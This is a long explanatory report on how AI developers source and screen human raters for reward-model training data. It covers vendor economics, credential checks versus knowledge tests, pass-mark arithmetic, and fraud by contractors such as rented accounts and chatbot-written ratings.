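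The model with the top score on RM-Bench was trained on judgments from raters who were required to know a language but not to hold a degree. The model trained on STEM comparisons did about as well as the one trained on general comparisons, with roughly a quarter of the data. This could be because degree holders give better labels, because STEM questions make more informative pairs, or because a reward model gains little from the last 14,000 general comparisons. On JudgeBench's 42 coding problems, the model trained only on software engineers' judgments scored 54.8 percent and the model trained on general ones scored 59.5 percent, a difference of two problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because they had told the engineers to weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness.

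NVIDIA's design cannot isolate the effect of credentials because no general raters judged the STEM or code pairs. A reward model's better score might instead come from harder prompts, the 17 newer models that wrote the answers, or filtering. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best on each pair and dropped pairs with large remaining disagreements. After that, kappa was almost identical for general raters (0.896), degree holders (0.894) and software engineers (0.897), as one might expect once the filter had removed most disagreement from all three groups. A clean test would have both kinds of rater judge the same pairs and then train one reward model on each set of labels. Jha's study of MultiPref had labels from both kinds of rater but trained no reward models on them.

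The reward model built on general, STEM and code comparisons did help in training, raising a language model's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. But an older reward model from the HelpSteer2 project raised the same language model's score to 80.7, so most of the improvement was available without a degree requirement. NVIDIA also told raters to skip requests for advice on medicine, law, finance or insurance, which are among the fields where developers now seek specialists most eagerly.

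### Labeling companies and recruiters

Until 2025, Scale AI was the obvious place to buy ratings. It had supplied OpenAI in 2019 and 2022, as well as NVIDIA. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a profile of one of Scale's rivals written for an investment firm, puts Scale's 2024 revenue at about $870 million. Surge AI, which started in 2020 and grew without outside investment, took in more than $1.2 billion in 2024. Its customers included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.

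Scale AI now recruits specialists through a platform called Outlier. On an undated page, *The human experts behind frontier AI*, the company advertises "millions of experts" in more than 370 fields and 120 countries. These are Scale's own figures, and they don't include how many people work in a given month.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, then stopped buying from Scale. According to Kim, Mercor, Surge and other vendors quickly took up the business. Demand for specialists had begun before the deal. NVIDIA had published its ratings from credentialed specialists three months earlier, and Mercor had been moving into the field since 2024.

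Mercor began in January 2023 as a recruiter. Its three founders, then 19-year-old students, used WhatsApp and spreadsheets to match software developers in India with American start-ups. Later that year, they built an AI interviewer to handle the volume. When AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic started looking for doctors, lawyers and scientists, Mercor already had a way to find and interview them. Its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $75 million in February 2025 and $450 million in October 2025. Its chief executive said the figure passed $2 billion in June 2026 (cited in Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*).

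Several competitors also moved from recruiting into AI training. Turing had placed software developers with companies before OpenAI hired it to help train models that write code. Micro1 started as an AI recruiter and grew its annualized revenue from $7 million to over $100 million during 2025. Handshake, which ran a job site for college students, entered the business in 2025. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (2026) reports that Handshake's gross annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion, after $5 million to $10 million a year earlier. The success of former recruiters suggests that finding qualified people had become harder than managing their labels.

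The vendors' headcounts are difficult to compare because they count different things.

| Vendor | Figure | People counted | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | About 1 million | Raters in its network | Kim, February 2026 |
| Turing | Over 3 million | Software developers in its pool | Kim, February 2026 |
| Handshake | 18 million | Students and alumni on its job site | Kim, February 2026 |
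| Mercor | Over 30,000 | Active contractors | Kim, for October 2025 |

Mercor's later figures show that its network is much larger than its daily workforce. Its chief executive wrote in November that more than five million experts in the network were getting paid to train models (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Yet The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that the company paid 30,000 contractors a day, about one for every 170 people in the network. Most of the five million must have only signed up or worked occasionally. The count of 30,000 had barely changed since October 2025, although revenue had more than quadrupled. Either the same number of people were doing more hours or better-paid work, or the company was repeating an old round number.

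A few companies buy nearly all this work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a financial document obtained by The Information that put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. To widen its customer base, Mercor is selling evaluations to banks and other large companies. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it also plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to reach Chinese model developers.

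### Why demand shifted

Models improved until general raters could no longer see what was wrong with many answers. NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings reflect part of this change. Between the first two collections, the average coherence score rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. The correlation between correctness and overall helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. When almost all answers read well, their quality depends mainly on whether they are correct. But the same raters gave all these scores, so the figures indicate how much perceived correctness mattered to them, not whether they judged it accurately.

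By 2025 developers were using automatic checks directly as rewards when training models in mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues point out that the same developers still wanted human feedback wherever they couldn't easily verify an answer. That left raters to judge explanations, advice, the readability of code and most professional work.

Evaluating professional work also began to require raters to write rubrics. For APEX, a benchmark that Mercor released in October 2025, about 100 experts helped to prepare 200 cases in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, each of which would take a professional one to eight hours. The rubrics average 29 criteria per case, or about 5,800 in all. A crowdworker can choose between two legal memos, even if badly, but can hardly list the points that a good memo must contain.

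Vendors expect demand to keep growing. Foody argues that better models need more specialized knowledge, and points to more than 800 US occupations with work that nobody has yet used to evaluate models. He sells that knowledge, so his forecast deserves some caution, and buyers' behavior is better evidence. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists even though they had the strongest models to use as raters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) found recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. This spending shows that developers expect expert judgments to be worth the money, though it doesn't measure how much better the resulting models are.

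Demand for any one specialty may be short-lived. The journalist Josh Dzieza, quoted by Longreads, says a particular gig lasts only until models can imitate the skill. One chemist he met had found work demonstrating poker and singing. Some researchers also expect simulated software environments, in which models practice a job and receive automatic rewards, to replace some human feedback. Mercor seems to be preparing for this, since it bought Deeptune, a maker of such environments, in July 2026.

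### What general raters still do

Generalists still do some of the rating. The general part of HelpSteer3-Preference, whose raters needed no subject credential, was the largest, with 46 percent of the comparisons. Kim lists summarization, following instructions and conversation among the tasks that generalists still handle for Mercor. An engaging story has no answer key, and a literature degree may not make someone a better judge of whether readers will enjoy it. Fluent speakers are also hard to replace in languages other than English.

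Questions about community standards still call for a representative sample of the public. Coyne adds that such a group probably has authority over a model's behavior only if the developer agrees to defer to it. A network of doctors and lawyers is a poor source for such a sample, and recruiting one can be difficult. OpenAI could not legally hire its InstructGPT contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge and took their answers into account.

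## How are expert raters screened, and do tests choose better than credentials?

The best-documented projects screen specialists by credentials (degrees, licences, employers or years of experience) and by tests (a domain exam or a trial of the rating task). Checking credentials costs little, so recruiters usually do it first and test only the people who pass.

### From referral to continued review

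For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, ByteDance's Seed research team recruited people through direct registration, peer referrals and partner vendors. Mercor shares earnings with people who refer others and collects endorsements from teammates in weekly surveys. A colleague may know that someone works carefully, which a CV can't prove, but referral payments also give people a reason to recommend friends. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people in natural resource management, how participants were recruited made no clear difference to the accuracy of their estimates. Only seven had answered an advertisement, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

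Checking CVs and licences establishes who candidates are and what training they completed. Mercor's *Background Check* covers identity, credentials and criminal history. The Seed team counted 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences among its more than 1,000 experts. A licence shows that someone passed a demanding exam after years of training, perhaps two decades ago, but not whether they read AI outputs carefully. Some credentials are closer to the work of rating. People who have refereed papers, for example, have practised finding faults in other people's work. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce research on language models, required each of its 30 specialists to meet at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications, two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and experience of reviewing for such venues or comparable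 standing.

Mercor uses an AI model to interview applicants. According to Mercor's help page *AI interview*, the model asks role-specific questions for about 20 minutes, produces a transcript and evaluates the answers. Some interviews explore technical experience in depth, while others test language or reasoning. The company keeps the result, so a physician who has passed an interview on diagnosis does not have to repeat it for the next project. Applicants may retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how often they did. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, reports that Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 but had conducted a little over 100,000 interviews, which suggests that it assessed most applicants without one.

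The help page calls the AI interview "the standard and only method for screening candidates", but people take part too. Mercor's staff review the interviews, according to Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. Mercor's job advertisement *Expert Interviewer* offers $50 to $60 an hour to interview shortlisted engineers for an AI developer's project and score them against a rubric. Applicants for some roles also analyze AI responses in a written exercise.

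An interview shows whether candidates can explain their field and handle follow-up questions. It is a weaker test of whether they would notice a wrong sign in someone else's long derivation. Interviewers may also overrate confident speakers, for much the same reason that non-expert raters overrate fluent wrong answers. Since leading models outscore experts on GPQA, an AI interviewer can probably recognize a wrong answer to a textbook question. It is less likely to recognize one on questions that models get wrong, which are largely what developers hire experts for. Mercor's page describes the procedure but gives no figures on how well interview results predict later work.

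A domain exam measures knowledge directly, provided that candidates answer without help. One exam usually covers a whole discipline, but *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of video talks made from research papers, gave raters a short exam for each paper. Raters had to answer at least seven of ten background questions correctly from their own knowledge before they could judge the video. This screens out people whose training doesn't cover the paper, but someone has to write a new exam for each paper. The questions also have to be fairly easy for most experts to pass. If they were as hard as those in GPQA, where experts average 65 percent, only about half of the experts would get seven or more right.

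In a trial task, candidates do a sample of the real work and a more experienced person reviews it. Mercor's *Work trial* describes a paid version in which the project lead accepts or rejects the candidate without giving individual feedback. ByteDance's team let some candidates revise weak submissions, so the trial was partly training. A trial exposes people who know the subject but ignore instructions or explain their judgments badly. However, its reliability depends on the reviewer, and candidates probably take more care over a trial than over their two-hundredth item. In Wen's experiment on misleading models, the 35 readers who got through a ten-item trial still misjudged about two answers in five, even before the model was trained with RLHF, though they had only three minutes for each answer.

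A training quiz checks whether raters have understood the instructions. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, required raters to complete a tutorial and then pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. Three stories may be enough to catch a misunderstanding, but they are too few to measure skill.

The same researchers kept checking raters after every batch, measuring how often each one agreed with the others, how long a typical story took and how much that time varied. They then graded the work of raters with unusual results by hand and had other people redo about 360 responses. Unlike an entry test, checks like these can find raters who rush or lose interest on the job.

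Reviewing raters during a project requires enough items that several raters have labeled. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labeled car advertisements, the researchers planned to remove any of 44 rater accounts that agreed poorly with both an AI model and other raters. Raters had so few items in common that this rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two accounts based only on their agreement with the model. Those accounts had kappas of 0.03 and 0.23 with the model, compared with 0.64 between human raters, and a manual review of all 30 affected records confirmed that both had misread the task. This method would be riskier on specialist questions, because a rater who is right where the model is wrong will also disagree with it.

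### ProfBench and Xpertbench

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, screened raters with an interview, a background check and a quiz. ProfBench and Xpertbench used more steps and put most of their effort into different ones.

| | ProfBench | *Xpertbench* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | More than 1,000 |
| Record | Doctorate, MBA or equivalent experience | At least three years of practical experience |
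| Tests | Interview; test of domain knowledge and understanding of the task | Domain exam, then trial task |
| First draft of the rubric | Rater, without AI | AI model, then revised by an expert |
| Review | Reviewer approves each stage | Second expert reviews each rubric; senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks |
| Limit per person | Five tasks | Three tasks |

Wang and colleagues relied heavily on selection already done by employers and universities. Consultants generally needed two years at one of seven large firms, such as McKinsey or Deloitte, or four years elsewhere. Finance specialists needed two years at a selective bank, and scientists needed a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities. A developer who hires from such places benefits from their exams and interviews without paying for them, but also inherits any mistakes or biases in them. The rules allowed exceptions.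 The reported percentages correspond to 17 people with doctorates, seven with MBAs, and 14 with other related degrees and work experience.

The interviews varied by field. Interviewers asked finance candidates about past deals, including the risks and the alternatives they had considered. They tested how deeply scientists understood their field and how well they could take in new information. The separate test covered subject knowledge, attention to detail and the ability to work with ambiguous instructions.

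After this screening, reviewers still marked 41.4 percent of the raters' criteria as needing improvement. A criterion may be vague or badly weighted without being false, and stricter reviewers would mark more of them, so this figure isn't an error rate. But it does suggest that careful recruitment doesn't remove the need for review.

ByteDance's team put more weight on performance. Candidates did the trial task under the same instructions as the full project, and at least one senior specialist judged the result. This tests almost exactly the skill the project needs. However, the experts then revised rubrics that an AI model had drafted, which makes it easier to overlook a missing criterion than writing rubrics from scratch does. Neither account of recruitment gives a pass mark, the share of candidates who failed, or a comparison of test results with the quality of later work, so it is impossible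 to say which design chose better people.

### Records and measured performance

The main argument for credentials is that they reflect years of training. They are easy to check and cover a whole field, whereas a 20-question exam samples a small part of it. The gap between experts and able outsiders on GPQA shows how well a credential can separate trained people from untrained ones. Tests, however, measure the skill itself. They can also identify capable people with unusual careers and distinguish stronger chemists from weaker ones.

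In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) examined whether professional standing predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 participants from medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields, with zero to 50 years of relevant experience. Participants described their backgrounds to one another and rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected each person to do. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew.

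The ratings largely followed visible status, and their correlation with years of experience ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across the workshops. But their correlation with the size of a person's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that more highly rated people were closer to the truth, but none of these correlations with error was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

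Their data seem to me to need a more cautious reading.

Averaged over the six workshops, the correlation was about −0.17 before discussion and −0.21 after it, so higher-status experts tended to be slightly more accurate. Five to ten questions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well, and that noise weakens any correlation with accuracy. A vendor that relies on a ten-question exam also gets a noisy measure of each rater's accuracy.

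Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarize a much larger body of research on ordinary hiring. They compare methods by validity, the correlation between a candidate's result and later job performance, using estimates that they first published in 2022. If results and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of r means that someone who scores above average has a chance of

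1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of also performing above average. The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Hiring method | Validity | Above-average scorers who perform above average |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

A domain exam resembles a job knowledge test, and a trial task resembles a work sample. Both predict performance much better than years of experience do, so a vendor gains little by preferring a chemist with 15 years in the job to one with five. Even the best methods are far from certain, and their validity varies between workplaces. In about one workplace in ten, validity falls below 0.18 for structured interviews and below 0.23 for knowledge tests. Combining methods improves prediction, with an average validity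 of 0.47 across combinations of up to five common methods.

These figures apply only partly to rating. They describe overall performance in whole jobs, while a rater does one narrow task, so a well-made trial might be more predictive. The comparison does not include degrees or licences. It also does not establish the value of Mercor's AI interview, which adapts its questions to the candidate. Sackett and colleagues noted in 2023 that newer methods such as recorded video interviews still lacked a comparable body of evidence.

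Sackett and colleagues also explain that a selection method looks weaker among people who have already been screened, because they differ less from one another. If every candidate has a doctorate, the doctorate can't predict who will do best. The studies of experts therefore don't contradict the gap on GPQA. Credentials are good at keeping out untrained people, but tests are better at choosing among trained candidates.

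Candidates can study for knowledge tests, which Sackett and colleagues regard as an advantage because people can improve. This helps a vendor if candidates become better raters by learning the material, such as acid-base chemistry, but not if they just memorize leaked answers.

### What a pass mark lets through

A short test makes mistakes even when its questions are good. Suppose a vendor sets 20 questions at GPQA's difficulty and passes everyone who gets at least ten right. For a candidate who answers a share p of such questions correctly, the chance of exactly k correct answers is

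C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. Adding up the chances from ten to 20 gives a pass rate of 95 percent for an expert with p = 0.65 and 10 percent for a non-expert with p = 0.34.

The share of experts among those who pass a test also depends on who applies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are experts, and the test passes 94.7% of experts and 10.3% of non-experts. About 95 experts and 93 non-experts pass, so about half of those admitted are not experts. In general, passing a test multiplies the odds that a candidate is an expert by the ratio of the two pass rates. Here that ratio is 0.947/0.103, or about 9.2, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 to roughly even.

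The table shows what a higher pass mark, a longer test or a second test would change for the same 1,000 applicants.

| Test | Experts admitted | Non-experts admitted | Non-experts among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 10 to pass | 95 | 93 | 50% |
| 20 questions, 12 to pass | 76 | 14 | 15% |
| 40 questions, 20 to pass | 98 | 24 | 20% |
| 40 questions, 22 to pass | 93 | 5 | 5% |
| Two tests of 20 questions, 10 to pass each | 90 | 10 | 10% |

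Raising the pass mark on the short test keeps out most non-experts but also rejects almost a quarter of the experts, who are scarce. Doubling the number of questions and raising the mark slightly keeps nearly as many experts as the original test and admits only five non-experts. Under the know-or-guess model used earlier, the admitted raters' average label accuracy would rise from 66 to 76 percent, almost the level of experts alone.

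Two separate tests do slightly worse than one long test with a pass mark of 22, because an expert who does badly on one test is rejected, however well they do on the other. But the vendor has to mark only about 23,800 answers instead of 40,000, because only the 188 people who passed the first test take the second. A second stage is more useful if it measures something different, as a trial task does. Another exam removes people who were lucky the first time, but not those who are good at exams and careless when judging other people's answers.

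Allowing retakes makes a test worse at screening out non-experts. If a non-expert could take the 20-question test up to four times, with new questions each time, the chance of passing at least once would rise from 10 to 35 percent. About three-quarters of those admitted would then be non-experts. Mercor's limit of three retakes applies to an interview, not a test like this one, but for the same reason it makes sense to show hiring managers the number of attempts.

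Credentials matter in this calculation because they change who takes the test. Suppose half the candidates left after a CV check are experts. Of those who then pass the original 20-question test, 10 percent are non-experts, the same share as after two tests without a CV check. The CV check is cheaper than a second test, but it rejects experts whose knowledge doesn't show on their CVs.

Many real applicants would score around 50 percent rather than fall into two distinct groups. A pass mark of ten would admit some of them and reject others almost at random. A longer test reduces this problem but can't remove it.

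### Answering questions and judging answers

Raters need to know the subject, but knowledge alone may not make them good judges, because they have to decide whether to believe an answer rather than find one, as they would in an exam. They may have to spot one bad step in two pages of good prose, decide how much it matters, and accept a sound method that they would not have chosen.

*Don't overthink it* examines how people detect errors in diagrams of business processes. High-performing experts were better than weaker experts at recognizing diagrams without errors, but they found errors no more often and were more inclined to pass faulty diagrams as sound. Their scores would have been too low in a trial with only wrong answers and too high in one with only right answers. A rating trial therefore needs both kinds of answer, with separate scores for errors caught and correct answers accepted.

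Working in an area may even make people too trusting of its results. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers estimated the probability that other scientists' experiments would succeed when repeated. They gave probabilities of 75 percent or more in 63 percent of forecasts about studies in their own area and 51 percent of forecasts about other studies. Forecast error is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers scored 0.61 in their own area and 0.52 outside it. That difference could be chance, but both scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 percent.

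*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing a screening score with later accuracy in judging other people's work. Before a workshop, 25 participants, most of them graduate students or early-career researchers in psychology, took a 22-question quiz on statistics and research practice. They then read 25 published claims from the social and behavioral sciences and estimated the probability that each would hold up in a repeat study. Other researchers had already run these studies, so the answers were known. Participants first judged each claim alone, then discussed it in groups of five and judged it again.

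People with higher quiz scores made smaller errors. The correlation between quiz score and error was −0.34 before discussion, which could be due to chance, and −0.46 after it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.08. Wintle and colleagues detected no link between credentials and accuracy. This favors tests over credentials, but a study of 25 people from similar backgrounds is too small to rule out a moderate effect of credentials.

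The benefit of a high quiz score was also small. Each additional correct answer lowered a participant's Brier score by about 0.006. Five more correct answers would lower it by about 0.03, while the best and worst participants were 0.11 apart. Group discussion improved the average score by the same amount as five more correct answers. A developer with a fixed budget might gain as much by letting adequate raters discuss hard items as by searching for better raters, as long as the raters first judge the items separately.

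OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT did not make raters more consistent, but this is little evidence on whether tests choose experts better than credentials do, because the trial tasks did not test specialist knowledge. For better evidence, vendors would need to record each rater's screening results and compare them with the rater's later judgments on items with known answers. Published datasets are unlikely to provide this evidence, since *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) cites a review of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control.

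### Measuring raters while they work

Developers can also measure accuracy on the job, which makes them less dependent on the entry test. Roger Cooke's classical model, a method from risk analysis, does this with seed questions. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, these are questions from the expert's own field with known answers, which experts answer along with the questions that the analyst actually wants to settle. Experts usually give a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. On 20 seed questions, the truth should fall inside about 18 of the ranges. The method computes a calibration score C, which is high when the ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, and an information score I, which is high when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight in the combined answer is proportional to

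C × I

if C reaches a minimum level, and is zero otherwise.

In 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that their ranges fitted the known answers acceptably well. An expert who knows a lot about the field can still fail by giving ranges that are too narrow. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 applications when analysts judged both methods on the same seed questions that had set the weights. The advantage shrank when analysts held some of the questions back for testing, and it is still debatable whether it justifies the effort of writing seed questions.

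Developers can check raters with an equivalent of seed questions, by hiding pairs whose better answer they already know among the ordinary pairs. They can use the results to identify raters to retrain or remove, and also to decide how much each rater's vote counts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a procedure for deciding when an AI grader can replace human raters, includes an option to weight raters by a quality score, such as one from a qualification test. If raters err independently, the best weight for a vote is ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the rater's probability of picking the better answer. This is the same quantity as the reward model's score gap, and it is 1.19 for GPQA's experts and 0.24 for its non-experts. One expert should therefore outvote four non-experts who agree with one another, but not five.

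Seed questions require known answers, which are hard to obtain for an investment memo or a disputed diagnosis. The psychologist James Shanteau and his colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require known answers. It divides how much a person's judgments vary between different cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated. Raters who guess get a low ratio, but the measure doesn't catch raters who consistently apply a bad rule, such as always preferring the longer answer.

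Hidden pairs also take longer to screen raters, because even someone who guesses gets half of them right. Under the know-or-guess model, telling the expert from the non-expert takes about twice as many pairs as four-option exam questions, so matching a 40-question exam would take roughly 84 pairs. If one pair in 20 is a hidden test, a rater would have to judge nearly 1,700 pairs to reach that number. An exam is therefore more practical for initial screening, even though hidden pairs test something closer to the skill the developer is paying for.

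## How do unqualified raters and AI-written work get through?

A vendor that tries to hire a chemist to compare two answers may not get a chemist's judgment. The person hired may never have studied chemistry. A real chemist may let someone else work under their name, or paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. A degree check can catch someone who never studied chemistry, but not a chemist who uses a chatbot.

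### People without the required degree

The best-known case of missing credentials is "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI program that supplied training data to Google and was supposed to employ experts in their fields. Inc. magazine reported on it in 2025, using internal documents and interviews with former contractors. According to Landymore's summary, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. A former queue manager, who approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but that nobody verified them. Scale's allocation team once added 800 spammers to this manager's team.

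Many spammers still collected their pay. After Scale caught them, some used a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) to return. In its memos, Scale called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes qualified experts in those countries and does little to stop impostors who use a VPN.

Scale disputes the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said in a statement reprinted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That reply is about what reached Google, not whether the contributors had degrees. The claim about degrees rests on former workers' memories. It is unclear how much spam reached Google's models, and a developer might not notice it from a reward model's output. When Wu reversed half the labels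 in a training set, choosing the answer with the highest reward score was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores kept rising.

### Rented and sold accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified accounts on Outlier, Scale's platform for specialists. Outlier sets wages by country, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns far more than an Indian one. Sellers advertise accounts as "ready to task" in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Buyers connect through residential proxies, which make their traffic appear to come from a home in the right country and are harder to detect than commercial VPNs.

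A reporter posing as a Spanish resident soon heard from a man with a Kenyan phone number, who wanted the reporter's personal details and photo ID to open an account. He said he obtained ten such accounts a day. Another seller asked $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded $30 and another $50, and never handed it over. When the reporters advertised for someone to work on an account for 40 percent of its earnings, they talked to six Kenyans. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half. Another offered a team to work on mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

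Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that its checks catch some fraud. The sellers' figures are poor evidence of how common the trade is, because the sellers had reason to exaggerate and at least one was a swindler. The work isn't necessarily bad, since the man on the Canadian account claimed experience in mathematics, chemistry and biology. But the exam scores and interview are the account holder's, so the developer doesn't know what expertise the person doing the work has.

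### Experts who hand their judgment to a chatbot

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, but he did not say how many. He had internal documents and the accounts of three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor. According to one document, the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time", that people often lost their places for it, and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught.

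Other contractors check for AI-written work by looking for repetitive wording, too many em dashes and very fast completion. They are told to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They aren't allowed to use AI themselves, including Grammarly, or AI-detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also can't tell raters why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

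One contractor admitted turning to AI for "a little boost" and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. A Mercor spokesperson said the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes experts as soon as it confirms they have done so. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst, which a ban on AI does not prevent.

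Higher pay may not solve the problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions rates above $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments, though not necessarily the ones where contractors were fired. Professional standing doesn't guarantee compliance either. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes 398 reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference who broke rules on AI use that they had explicitly accepted. These reviewers had their own papers under review, and the conference rejected 497 submissions as a penalty.

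### Why copied judgments matter most

Chatbots have made it much easier to cheat on an unsupervised exam. In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants, 100 of them experts, take a 40-question exam with a pass mark of 22. If everyone works alone, 93 experts and five non-experts pass. If one non-expert in ten uses a chatbot that is right 92 percent of the time, as GPT-5.2 is on GPQA, about 94 non-experts pass and make up half of those admitted. Raising the pass mark makes this worse, because a mark of 16 out of 20 would admit 98 percent of the chatbot users but only 12 percent of the honest experts.

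Copied judgments can also look like an improvement. Suppose honest experts pick the better answer in 77 percent of pairs and a chatbot does so in 92 percent. If 35 percent of raters copy the chatbot, average label accuracy rises to 82 percent. But on the pairs the chatbot gets wrong, accuracy falls from 77 to 50 percent, so a reward model learns nothing from them. If more raters copy, it starts to learn the chatbot's mistakes. Those pairs are the main reason for hiring experts, because a developer who wants a chatbot's opinion can get it openly from an AI grader.

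If the chatbot is the model in training or a close relative, the model is trained on its own preferences, or similar ones, as if they were human. Using a chatbot can also change written work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people to answer a survey about drones and privacy. Answers that seemed to come from a language model were more alike in meaning than the others, and they included a request to delete personal data only about a third as often. An expert who lets a chatbot write a rubric might likewise leave out a requirement that most people in the field would include.

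### Identity checks, interviews and monitoring

An identity check at sign-up fails when the seller of an account has borrowed a real person's documents. Vendors can repeat the check during the work, which makes it harder to rent out accounts but doesn't stop raters from using AI. The checks are also intrusive. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over Outlier's tracking and biometric checks, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. Scale rejects the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

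A live interview can expose someone without training, especially if the interviewer shows the candidate a flawed solution and asks follow-up questions. Candidates may still read answers from a second screen. An interview of perhaps half an hour also can't show whether an expert will do the following months of work unaided.

Software can monitor raters while they work. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said that some contractors had been using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. Software can also log typing rhythm, switches between browser tabs and attempts to copy or paste. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends such logs but warns that recording which pages people visit may break legal or institutional rules.

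Xu and Malkin measured how well several of these signals work, though on survey respondents rather than experts. Their main rule flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. It flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk in the same five-minute survey. Every participant had an approval rate above 98 percent on their platform, so a good record offered little protection. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

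Frequent tab switching agreed with this rule for 79.9 percent of participants, barely better than the 77 percent agreement from assuming everyone was honest. Suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of ten minutes against six, although the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's reviewers may therefore miss many AI users if they rely on unusually fast work to spot them.

Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk but still suspected at least 27.5 percent of participants of using AI. Useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, replaced some of the copying and came from 29.4 percent of participants. The study had no keystroke records for 13.7 percent, perhaps because they had disabled the tracking. Paste logs are even less useful when a rater only has to click A or B. A rater can also photograph the question with a phone, which leaves no trace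 on the monitored computer.

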